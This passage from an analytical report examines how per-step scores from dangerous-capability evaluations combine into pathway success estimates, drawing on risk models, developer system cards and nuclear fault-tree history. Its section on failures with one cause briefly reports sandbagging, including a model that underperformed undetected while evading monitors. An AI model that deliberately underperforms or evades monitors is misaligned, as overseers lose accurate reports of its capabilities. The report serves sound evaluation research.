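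The product can also understate the ratio. Suppose a tenth of actors are experts who pass each step 90 percent of the time, and the rest are novices who pass 10 percent of the time. If AI raises the experts to 99 percent and does nothing for the novices, the average step score rises only from 0.18 to 0.189. Over ten steps, the product grows by a factor of 1.6, but the true success rate grows by a factor of 2.6. Helping people who were already close to succeeding can therefore matter more than the change in the average score suggests.

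Conditional probabilities don't remove this problem if analysts estimate them for people working without AI and then reuse them for people with AI. Anterola and colleagues write that if AI makes the first, mainly informational stage easier, the gain carries through the whole product. That is true only if people who pass the first stage because of AI do as well in later stages as those who would have passed without it.

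Suppose 1,000 people attempt a pathway with a planning step and a practical step. A hundred are experts, who pass planning 90 percent of the time and the practical step 50 percent of the time. The other 900 are novices, who pass planning 10 percent of the time and the practical step 1 percent of the time. On average, 180 people pass planning and about 46 of them complete the pathway, so the conditional probability of passing the practical step after passing planning is about 0.26. AI then raises the novices' success at planning to 90 percent and changes nothing else, so 900 people now pass planning. Reusing the 0.26 figure gives about 230 full successes, but the true average is about 53, because the additional people are all novices and nearly all of them fail the practical step.

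Estimating each group separately avoids this error. The experts still produce 45 successes, while the novices' total rises from about 1 to 8. Making the probabilities depend on the actor's tier, as the biological model does, is therefore especially useful for estimating uplift.

### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

The same reasoning can show which actors are most likely to succeed. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) examines whether the greater biological risk comes from the many actors with few resources or the few powerful ones. In its model, an actor must pass N steps between forming an intention and causing a biological event. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, from near 0 for weak actors to near 1 for strong ones. Power follows a power law across actors, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

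This is a latent-ability model with power in the place of θ. The steps are independent for an actor of given power, but across the whole population they are correlated, because a strong actor is strong at all of them. If the steps are equally hard, the expected number of events from actors at a given level of power is proportional to

(number of actors at that level) × (their chance of passing one step)ᴺ

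Sandberg and Nelson found that if an event occurred, a highly powered actor would probably be responsible, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. With fewer steps, however, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose 10,000 weak actors each pass a step 30 percent of the time, and ten strong actors each pass it 90 percent of the time.

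| Steps | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 270 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 24 | 5.9 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 3.5 |

Each additional step removes 70 percent of the remaining weak actors but only 10 percent of the strong ones, so strong actors outnumber weak ones among those who complete seven or more steps. A technology that let people skip steps could therefore change who the likely attackers are as well as how often attacks succeed.

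The product rule greatly underestimates success in this population. The average step score is 0.30, so over ten steps the rule predicts 0.06 successes among all 10,010 actors. The true expected number is about 3.5, almost 60 times as many. Yet the correlation between two step results is only about 0.002, because strong actors are a tiny share of the population. A correlation this small would be almost impossible to detect in a trial, and a trial with a hundred participants would probably include no strong actors.

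Sandberg and Nelson also considered steps that differ in difficulty and found that the hardest step is the main limit on actors. The sigmoid explains why. If the curve is very steep, each step has a threshold of power below which actors nearly always fail and above which they nearly always pass. An actor who clears the highest threshold clears them all, so pathway success reaches the upper Fréchet bound. If the curve is gentler, even strong actors sometimes fail at easier steps, and the weakest-link estimate is too high.

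These results depend on the assumed shapes of the two curves. The model also describes each actor by a single quantity, power, so it can't represent a group that has plenty of money but little technical skill. Such a group could fail at a step that the model treats as easy for it.

### Montague's reply

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the hardest step in developing a novel engineered organism meant to spread widely is testing whether it would spread outside the laboratory. Spread depends mainly on the environment, he argues, so a designer can't calculate it from the organism alone and would have to repeat large, costly tests after every redesign. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, and he doesn't expect AI to remove the obstacle.

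Montague concludes that only deliberate, well-resourced groups could succeed, so he wants governments to look for large testing programmes instead of restricting access to biotechnology tools. He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says saw the many weak actors as most of the danger. But their abstract names a highly powered actor as the likely perpetrator and says weaker actors matter more when there are fewer steps. The two papers are closer than he suggests, and differ mainly on whether easier early steps would give weak actors a realistic chance.

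His figures for the difficulty of testing come from argument rather than measurement, and he doesn't convert them into success probabilities. His argument also leaves out known agents, which he considers less dangerous because defenders already understand them. It therefore can't show that weak actors are harmless on every biological pathway.

Even if Montague is right about the bottleneck, multiplying average scores could still greatly underestimate the success rate. Suppose one actor in 1,000 can pass the hardest step. The other four steps have an average success rate of 0.3 across all actors, but 0.9 among the few who can pass the hardest one. The product of the averages is about 8 in a million, while the true rate is about 660 in a million, or 81 times higher. The weakest-link rule gives 1,000 in a million, about 1.5 times too high. When there is a bottleneck, the two rules give similar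 estimates only if the other steps are easy for the population whose scores the analyst uses.

### Direction of the error

With exact scores, and outside the limiting case in which the weakest-link rule is right, the two rules usually err as follows:

| Source of the dependence | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Skill: better actors are better at every step | Too low | Too high |
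| Skill: actors good at one step are poor at another | Too high | Too high |
| Difficulty: hard targets are hard at every step | Too low | Too high |
| Difficulty: targets strong at one step are weak at another | Too high | Too high |
| Luck: a good or bad start affects the whole run | Too low | Too high |
| Early mistakes: they harm later steps, but step tests leave them out | Too high | Too high |
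| None: one actor, one target and independent luck | Exact | Too high |

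## Requiring every step to pass a threshold

The product rule and the weakest-link rule both produce a probability, but a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards wants a yes or no. An all-steps threshold gives that answer directly. Evaluators can use it to raise an alarm if every step meets its threshold, or to rule the pathway out if any step falls short.

### What a pass and a failure imply

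Failing one threshold supports a firmer conclusion than passing all of them. If the scores are exact, a score of 0.1 at one step limits the whole pathway's chance of success to 0.1, unless a human expert or another route can replace that step. A pathway that passes every threshold can still be unlikely to succeed. Ten independent steps at 0.8 each give an overall chance of only 0.11, and reaching 0.5 would require about 0.93 at each step.

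Shared skill changes both figures. The second row below uses the Beta(a,1) model, in which some actors are better than others at every step.

| How the ten steps are related | Pathway success with 0.8 at each step | Score needed at each step for 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Shared skill, Beta(a,1) | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Passing the hardest step means passing all | 0.80 | 0.50 |
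| Failures spread as widely as possible | 0 | 0.95 |

If each of ten steps just meets a threshold of 0.8, the whole pathway could succeed anywhere from 0 to 80 percent of the time. Evaluators who want an alarm at a particular level of pathway success need a higher threshold for longer pathways, and they have to assume something about how the steps are related.

The rule can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 on each of five independent steps. A model that scores exactly 0.8 at every step passes, and would complete the pathway 33 percent of the time. A model that scores 0.99 at four steps and 0.75 at the fifth fails, but would complete the pathway 72 percent of the time.

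### How often chance decides the result

Scores are noisy, and when every step must pass a threshold, noise in any of the scores can change the overall result. Suppose each of five tests has 50 items and a threshold of 0.80, or 40 correct answers. A model with a true score of 0.85 on every test is above the threshold on all five. It passes any one test with probability 0.88, but all five with probability only 0.88⁵, or 0.53.

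| True score on every test | Passes one test | Passes all five | Passes all five if the mark is 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |

The rule almost never wrongly flags the model at 0.75, but it misses the model at 0.85 nearly half the time. Dividing the pathway into more steps makes misses more common. With ten such tests, the model at 0.85 passes them all only 28 percent of the time.

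Longer tests help. With 200 items in each of the five tests, the same model passes them all about 89 percent of the time. Evaluators can also lower the mark, as in the last column, but this causes more false alarms. They can get the same protection by counting a step as failed only when its score is so far below the mark that bad luck is unlikely to explain it.

### Several failures with one cause

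These calculations treat the errors on different tests as independent, but a single problem can lower a model's scores at many steps and make it fail several tests. The model might refuse the questions, lack suitable tools or deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In each case the model is *under-elicited*, meaning that the test doesn't bring out everything it can do.

Suppose a model has failed three of the 50-item tests, and its true score is either 0.75 or 0.85 on all of them. A model at 0.75 fails each test 74 percent of the time, and a model at 0.85 fails each 12 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, three of them are about 230 times as likely from the weaker model. But suppose there is a 20 percent chance that poor elicitation makes the stronger model perform like the weaker one on every test. Three failures are then only about five times as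 likely from the weaker model. The ratio is about three after one failure, and more failures can't raise it above five, because there is always a 20 percent chance that the stronger model is performing like the weaker one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four biology tests used to judge whether the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. All four concern laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and each has a threshold. Refusals lowered several of the scores at once.

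| Test | Mark | Score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the raw scores, Astra passed two tests and failed two. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit, and by that count Astra passed three. The difference came from the tacit-knowledge test, where refusals and incomplete safe answers accounted for 16 of the 60 questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran separate tests on Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Doing the same here gives 38 correct out of 44, or 86 percent, which is also above the threshold.

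For its more demanding biology tests, OpenAI also used a version of the model trained not to refuse. That addresses refusals but not sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Astra could underperform on tests without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

### What examiners know about the choice

Examiners have long chosen between two ways of combining marks. A *conjunctive* rule requires a pass in every part, while a *compensatory* rule adds or averages the parts, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Driving tests are usually conjunctive, since a perfect theory paper doesn't make up for a failed road test. A school that averages a pupil's marks over a year uses a compensatory rule.

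A compensatory rule is less sensitive to luck because good and bad luck partly cancel in a total, whereas one unlucky test is enough to fail a candidate under a conjunctive rule. If an examiner required 200 correct answers out of 250 across the five tests above, the candidate with a true score of 0.85 would pass about 99 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent under the conjunctive rule. But a total can hide a serious weakness. A candidate with true scores of 0.95 on four tests and 0.30 on the fifth would reach 200 about nine times in ten. If the five tests were the steps of a pathway, that candidate could complete it at most 30 percent of the time.

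For a professional licence, the worse mistake is usually to pass someone who isn't competent, so examiners can accept a conjunctive rule that fails some good candidates and let them retake the part they failed. With dangerous capabilities, the worse mistake is usually to clear a model that could complete the pathway, and a conjunctive rule makes that more likely. The equivalent of a retake would be to test the failed step again with better elicitation before relying on the failure.

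Examiners can also combine the two rules by setting a pass mark for the total and a lower minimum for each part. If evaluators set low minimums for the steps in a pathway, they would still detect a real bottleneck but wouldn't clear the model because of a slightly unlucky result at one step.

### How developers combine their tests

OpenAI publishes threshold scores for many of its tests but has no fixed formula for combining the results. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and calls the threshold scores on automated tests "indicative thresholds". Reaching one suggests that a model may have the corresponding level of capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation based on all the evidence, including the quality of the tests. If the model doesn't reach the thresholds, the group may conclude that it is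 below the level, or ask for further research.

Astra failed one of the four novice-level tests, ProtocolQA, even with refusals counted as correct. A rule that raises an alarm only when a model passes all four would therefore have cleared it, while a rule that requires only one pass would have raised an alarm. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, while noting that two of the tests it passed may have become too easy to be informative. For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological design and prediction. Astra passed none of these, so neither rule would have raised an alarm.

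Neither set of tests is an all-steps threshold in the full sense. OpenAI chose the novice-level tests because it considers laboratory skills one of the main bottlenecks, so these tests mostly measure the same part of the pathway in different ways. Three of the pass marks estimate the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the fourth comes from the most common expert answers, so none of them is a probability of success. Passing all four would show that the model knows as much as a good specialist about laboratory problems, but not how often a novice using it would succeed.

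OpenAI now says openly that some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of capability, although passing them doesn't show that a model has reached it. This explanation appears in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI also says there that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

Anthropic took the same cautious approach with Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025), the company tested the model with human trials, expert red-teaming (attempts to draw out dangerous help), knowledge questions and several kinds of virology and biology task. It couldn't rule out the level of help that calls for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview evaluations, describes a further move in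 2026 from yes-or-no thresholds to overall assessments of risk. By then the model had reached the top of many of the tests.

Anthropic's recent decisions often depend on comparing models. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automated AI research because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This is an all-tests rule that uses another model's scores instead of fixed pass marks. It avoids arguments about where to set the marks, but any mistake about the reference model carries over to the new one. Anthropic used a similar comparison for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2), and judged that it posed no more risk in this area than Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic had described its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 as much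 less clear than its decisions on earlier models. In September, it judged that the newer Mythos 5.1 also had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines its cyber threshold by outcome. According to Anterola and colleagues, a model reaches the threshold in the September 2025 framework if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The threshold doesn't specify any steps, so someone has to judge what results on separate steps imply about the outcome. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI's level depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the harm it adds.

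### Thresholds with "or"

OpenAI counts a model as High in cyber capability if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, including by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model that can automate only vulnerability discovery and exploitation may still reach the High level.

Other companies differ in which conditions they join with "and" and which with "or". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected the wording of thresholds from across the industry in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Amazon's threshold requires that a model enable a moderately skilled person both to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and to automate their exploitation, so a model that helped greatly with discovery alone would not meet it.

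When a model can reach a capability level by passing either of two tests, the alarm is easier to trigger. A model with a 26 percent chance of passing each of two independent tests by luck has a 45 percent chance of passing at least one. The level is also harder to rule out, because evaluators have to show that the model falls short on both tests.

OpenAI's biological Critical level shows why that can be difficult. A model reaches this level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full production cycle of a regulated or new threat without human intervention. The four Critical tests in the Astra card concern design and prediction. Failing them is evidence that a model doesn't meet the first condition, but little evidence about whether it can carry out a known process on its own.

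The Critical cyber level also has two routes: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) uses the first route to explain the company's decision that Astra had reached this level. The evidence included working exploits for a hardened browser and operating system. Because either route is enough, OpenAI didn't have to show that Astra could also carry out a whole attack.

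### When the tests disagreed

OpenAI's decision on an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, came closer to a true all-steps threshold. In past cyber incidents that caused severe harm by either of the High routes, OpenAI found that the attackers had always needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid discovery. It assigned one test to each skill and decided that excelling on all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the High level by either route.

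GPT-5.2-Codex had the best score of any OpenAI model so far on professional capture-the-flag challenges. On simulated networks, it solved 8 of 11 scenarios, one more than GPT-5.2 Thinking but one fewer than the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its score on the consistency test improved but didn't reach OpenAI's threshold. Irregular, an outside security company, measured success rates of 80 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, 79 percent on network attacks and 49 percent on evading detection. The model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI concluded that the model lacked the consistency needed for the High level.

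The three tests also allowed different numbers of tries. OpenAI scored the capture-the-flag challenges on success within 12 tries and the network scenarios on at least one success in 16, but measured consistency by the success rate on a single try. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each independent try would pass a challenge 72 percent of the time with 12 tries and 81 percent with 16. Passing all three tests therefore doesn't show that a model could complete the three steps in one attempt.

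It is also unclear whether every attacker needs consistency. The past incidents show what human attackers needed, but someone who can run thousands of cheap attempts with a model may need less consistency, at least where failed attempts go unnoticed. OpenAI would reply that occasional mistakes are incompatible with the scaled operations it has in mind, which is plausible for attacks on well-monitored targets.

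The decision lasted for one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) introduced the company's first release treated as High in cybersecurity. By the time of Astra, OpenAI had retired both the capture-the-flag test and the consistency test because its models had become too good at them.

### Overall judgment and outside checks

The main argument for overall judgment is that a fixed rule cannot allow for a bad test. Refusals can hide a model's ability, and even a perfect score can overstate it. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of exploit writing, but OpenAI suspected that some of the vulnerabilities were in the model's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one recalled from training. OpenAI then built a second test from vulnerabilities disclosed after the training data ended, which someone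 applying a fixed rule to the first score would have had no reason to do.

Judgment can also lead to more caution, as it did when OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology despite the failed test. But it could also let a company dismiss an inconvenient pass as contaminated or too easy, and companies have a commercial interest in releasing their models. An outsider would have trouble showing that the decision was wrong. Developers often use private tests, which Anterola and colleagues say makes it difficult for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. They propose translating the thresholds into expected harm so that others can compare and audit them. Jackson and colleagues add that many current thresholds are only weakly connected to evidence.

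Much of the review also takes place inside the companies. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major releases but allows itself to redact or summarize results to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes newer requirements, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, but it names the same internal bodies as reviewers. The rules can also change. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical cyber level.

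Outside testers such as SecureBio and Irregular provide a partial check because they can measure a capability independently, but they don't decide how much a failed test should count against three passes. A developer could make that decision easier to check by publishing its thresholds and its rule for combining results before testing, then explaining in writing any departure from the rule. The developer could still discount a bad test, and outsiders could see each time it did so.

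## Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Unlike the three simpler rules, a fault tree can show alternative routes past a step, and a Bayesian network can show what several steps have in common. But either diagram accounts for dependence between steps only if the analyst includes it.

### Gates and cut sets

An analyst draws a fault tree by starting with the outcome (the *top event*) and working back to the component events that could produce it. In safety engineering, the top event is usually an accident and the component events are equipment failures. In a misuse pathway, the top event is the attacker's success and the component events are successful steps. In both cases, if the inputs to a gate are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of the input probabilities, and the probability at an OR gate is 1 minus the probability that none of the inputs occurs.

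Here is a small tree for a network intruder who has two ways in:

- Control of the network (AND)
  - Entry (OR)
    - Stolen password: 0.3
    - Unpatched server: 0.3
  - Movement between machines: 0.6
  - Control of the key systems: 0.5

If all four component events are independent, entry has a probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, and the whole attack has a probability of 0.51 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.15.

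A *minimal cut set* is a group of component events that is just enough to cause the top event, so if any one is removed, the rest are not enough. This tree has two, which both contain movement and control and differ only in whether the intruder uses the password or the server. Patching the server removes one set, while blocking movement between machines removes both. Large trees can have thousands of cut sets, so engineers find them with software such as SAPHIRE, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which then calculates the probability of the top event.

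Each cut set in the example has a probability of 0.09. Adding the two gives 0.18, which is too high because it counts twice the cases in which both routes work. This error is tiny for equipment that rarely fails. If all four events had a probability of 0.01, the sum would be too high by about half a percent. Attack steps can succeed half the time, so the error can be larger for them. Treating the two cut sets as independent gives 1 − 0.91² = 0.17, which is still too high because both sets need the same two later steps.

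### Opposite errors at the two gates

For any two events, whether or not they are independent,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If a shared skill makes A and B succeed together more often, the last term grows, which raises the probability at an AND gate and lowers the probability at an OR gate by the same amount. Two routes that each work 30 percent of the time give a 51 percent chance of entry if they are independent, but only 30 percent if they always succeed together, because the second route then never helps anyone who failed at the first.

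A tree with both kinds of gate contains both errors. In the next table, half the intruders are skilled and half are unskilled, and their average scores match those in the tree above.

| | Skilled | Unskilled | True average | Assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each way in | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Entry by either route | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Movement | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
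| Control | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole attack | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Assuming independence slightly overstates the chance of entry but understates the chance of the whole attack by almost half. It can instead overstate the chance of the whole attack when there are many routes and few shared steps. With ten ways in instead of two, assuming independence gives a 97 percent chance of entry, while the true average is 83 percent. If everyone were equally good at the later steps, the estimate for the whole attack would be too high by the same proportion.

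### How nuclear safety met the problem

Nuclear engineers struggled with dependent failures for decades. *WASH-1400*, a short history published by the NRC (Bartel, 2016), begins the story with a 1953 memorandum in which a statistician at General Electric proposed studying each event in the chain leading to a disaster separately and then combining the results. Within eight months the company had concluded that it couldn't get realistic probabilities this way.

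In 1965 a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. The commission blamed this huge underestimate on *common-cause failure*, in which several components or barriers fail for the same reason. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly. Multiplying their separate failure rates wrongly assumes that the failures are independent.

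The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first full-scale attempt to estimate reactor risk with fault trees. It included an appendix on bounding techniques for common-cause failures, which it called "common mode failures". Bounding means calculating the result under the extremes of dependence. If two barriers each fail with probability 0.01, the probability that both fail is 0.0001 if the failures are independent and 0.01 if they always coincide, so the bounds differ by a factor of 100.

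The study's executive summary gave little sign of such uncertainty. When the head of the Atomic Energy Commission presented the first estimates to Congress in 1974, she compared the chance of a major accident to that of drawing four of a kind in poker twice. The NRC now says the summary presented very low accident probabilities so confidently that it hid the uncertainty behind them.

The NRC asked seven outside experts to review the study. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), explains why the product rule is attractive. If an accident needs three independent events, each with a chance of one in a hundred, its probability is one in a million. Engineers can measure the events because they happen fairly often, and can learn from the partial failures. But if a common cause can bring about several of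 the events at once, the accident's probability is higher than the product, and it may come with less warning.

A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had shown this in March 1975, a few months before the final study appeared. It disabled various safety systems that were supposed to be independent backups for one another. Builders had broken the rules on keeping cables apart, which are meant to prevent a single fire from disabling both a system and its backups. Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure relief valves failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours.

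The Reactor Safety Study treated the timing of that last failure as random and calculated a 63 percent chance that it could have come sooner. Lewis and colleagues objected that the four valves failed together because their shared air supply had run out. They pointed out that, by the study's reasoning, a car that had just travelled 250 miles on a full tank would have about a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

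The reviewers couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. Common-cause failures might have made them too low, but cautious regulatory assumptions raised them, as did the failure to give credit to operators who improvise, as they did at Browns Ferry. The reviewers were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated", partly because nobody could quantify common-cause failures. Lewis repeated the point in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, was more favourable to the study. It concluded that the accident estimates were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

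Lewis and colleagues still recommended that the NRC use fault trees more widely. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down after the kind of small leak that the study had identified as an important risk. An unauthorized maintenance procedure had kept the backup pumps from working, much like the pumps in Bartel's example.

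### The beta factor

Engineers needed a correction simple enough to use in a large tree. The *beta-factor model*, which dates from the same period, splits each component's failure probability q into two parts. A share β comes from causes that disable all the components together, and the rest comes from independent causes. For two identical barriers,

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If each barrier fails with probability 0.01 and β is 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. The product rule gives 0.0001, which is about eleven times too low.

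| β | Two barriers both fail | Three barriers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 0.2 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Adding a third barrier makes total failure 100 times rarer if the barriers are independent, but hardly helps if β is 0.1. In their teaching slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen give this loss of redundancy as the main reason for modelling common causes. A designer would usually gain more by making the second barrier work on a different principle, which lowers β.

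An attacker succeeds at a step when the safeguards meant to stop them fail, so the beta-factor model could in principle describe several safeguards that share a blind spot. One obstacle is estimating β, the share of failures that have a common cause. Engineers estimate it from maintenance records, but there is no comparable record of attackers getting past several defences.

The formula is also an approximation for rare events. For two steps that each succeed 60 percent of the time, a β of 0.1 gives 0.35, slightly below the 0.36 expected under independence, when adding dependence should raise the estimate. Even for rare failures, the basic model assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. Rausand and Lundteigen also cover more flexible models, such as the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock may disable only some components.

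### Dependence between human tasks

People's mistakes have common causes too. An operator who has misunderstood the state of a reactor is likely to get the next few actions wrong. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for nuclear plants sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence between two successive tasks by judging, for instance, how close together they are in time and place. Each level has a formula for the chance of failing the second task after failing the first.

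In the table below, k is the chance of failing the second task if the two are independent. The last column applies the same formulas to success instead of failure, for a pathway with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

| Dependence | Chance of failure after a failure | If k = 0.01 | Success on the five-step pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
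| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.505 | 0.41 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

Each formula is a weighted average of k and certain failure, with a weight of 0, 5, about 14, 50 or 100 percent on certain failure. When k is 0.01, even low dependence makes a second failure about six times as likely.

The formulas don't fully suit attack pathways. With complete dependence, anyone who passes the first step passes them all, so the estimate for the whole pathway is 0.90. If the scores are marginal probabilities, that is impossible, because the chance of passing every step can't exceed the lowest score, 0.5 (the upper Fréchet bound). Starting with the hardest step resolves this, because complete dependence then gives 0.5. With high dependence, the same reordering lowers the estimate from 0.41 to 0.29. An analyst therefore has to decide what the scores mean and which step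 to start with before using these formulas.

The weights also have little evidence behind them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write that Swain and Guttmann assigned them without a documented technical basis and advised others to revise them once data became available. Analysts have instead used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park estimated the weight from experiments using

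weight = (observed chance of failure after a failure − k) / (1 − k)

They applied it to student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated weights ranged from 20 to 100 percent, all above the handbook's figure for moderate dependence.

These estimates are probably too high. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and six of the eight estimates depend on a single trial in which both actions failed. Every pair listed had at least one such trial, so none could show zero dependence. Yang and Park also set k at 0.001, a standard value from another method, although the students failed individual actions in 6 to 33 percent of trials. For one pair they estimated a weight of 53 percent, but using the students' own failure rate for the second action would give about 30 percent. They chose the outside value because they assumed the students' failure rates already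 included some dependence. They describe the analysis as preliminary. Professional operators made too few errors on the simulator for a similar study.

Their data hint at a cause, because the estimated weight was about 26 percentage points lower, other things equal, when the two actions used different parts of the control interface. A newer NRC model goes further by accounting for how failing the first action changes the circumstances of later ones, instead of only counting what the actions have in common.

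### A network with one skill node

The simplest useful Bayesian network has one node for the actor's skill, with an arrow to each step. In an example with four steps, skill is equally likely to be high or low. A high-skill actor passes each step 90 percent of the time, and a low-skill actor 50 percent. Given the actor's skill, the steps are independent. This is the latent-ability model with two levels of ability.

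The chance of completing all four steps is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.36

Each step has a marginal probability of 0.7, and 0.7⁴ is 0.24. An analyst who tested the steps separately on a mixed group and multiplied the results would therefore underestimate the number of successes by a third.

The network can also take in new evidence. Before any test, the chance that a given actor passes a step is 0.70. If the actor passes the first step, the chance that their skill is high rises from 0.5 to

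(0.5 × 0.9) / 0.7 ≈ 0.64

and the chance of passing the next step rises to 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 0.76. After two successes it is 0.81, and after three it is 0.84. Multiplying 0.70, 0.76, 0.81 and 0.84 gives 0.36 again, in line with the chain rule. A failure at the first step would instead have lowered the chance for the next one to 0.57.

This makes a network useful when one step is too dangerous to test. If two steps depend on the same skill, success at the one evaluators can test raises the estimate for the one they can't. The update applies only to the actor they tested. If one group of attackers is good at the tested step, that is little evidence about a different group. But if the actor is an AI model whose ability was uncertain, the new estimate applies to every later use of that model.

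Analysts can turn any fault tree into a Bayesian network by giving each gate a table that contains only zeros and ones. They can then add a skill node above the component events. Doing this for the tree with two ways in, as in the table of skilled and unskilled intruders, raised the estimate from 0.15 to 0.28.

### What a network costs

Each variable that affects a step makes the step's probability table larger. A step with one two-valued parent, such as high or low skill, needs two probabilities. Adding a second, such as high or low target difficulty, doubles that to four, and a step with five such parents needs 32. If the five parents have three levels each, the step needs 243. An analyst can replace the table with a formula, for example by assuming that each factor multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount. The formula needs far fewer numbers but rules out some interactions, such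 as a tool that helps only skilled people.

Even the two probabilities in the simplest table are hard to obtain. Step tests usually give one average, and many different pairs of success rates produce the same average:

| Success rate with high skill | Success rate with low skill | Average step score | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
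| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.51 |

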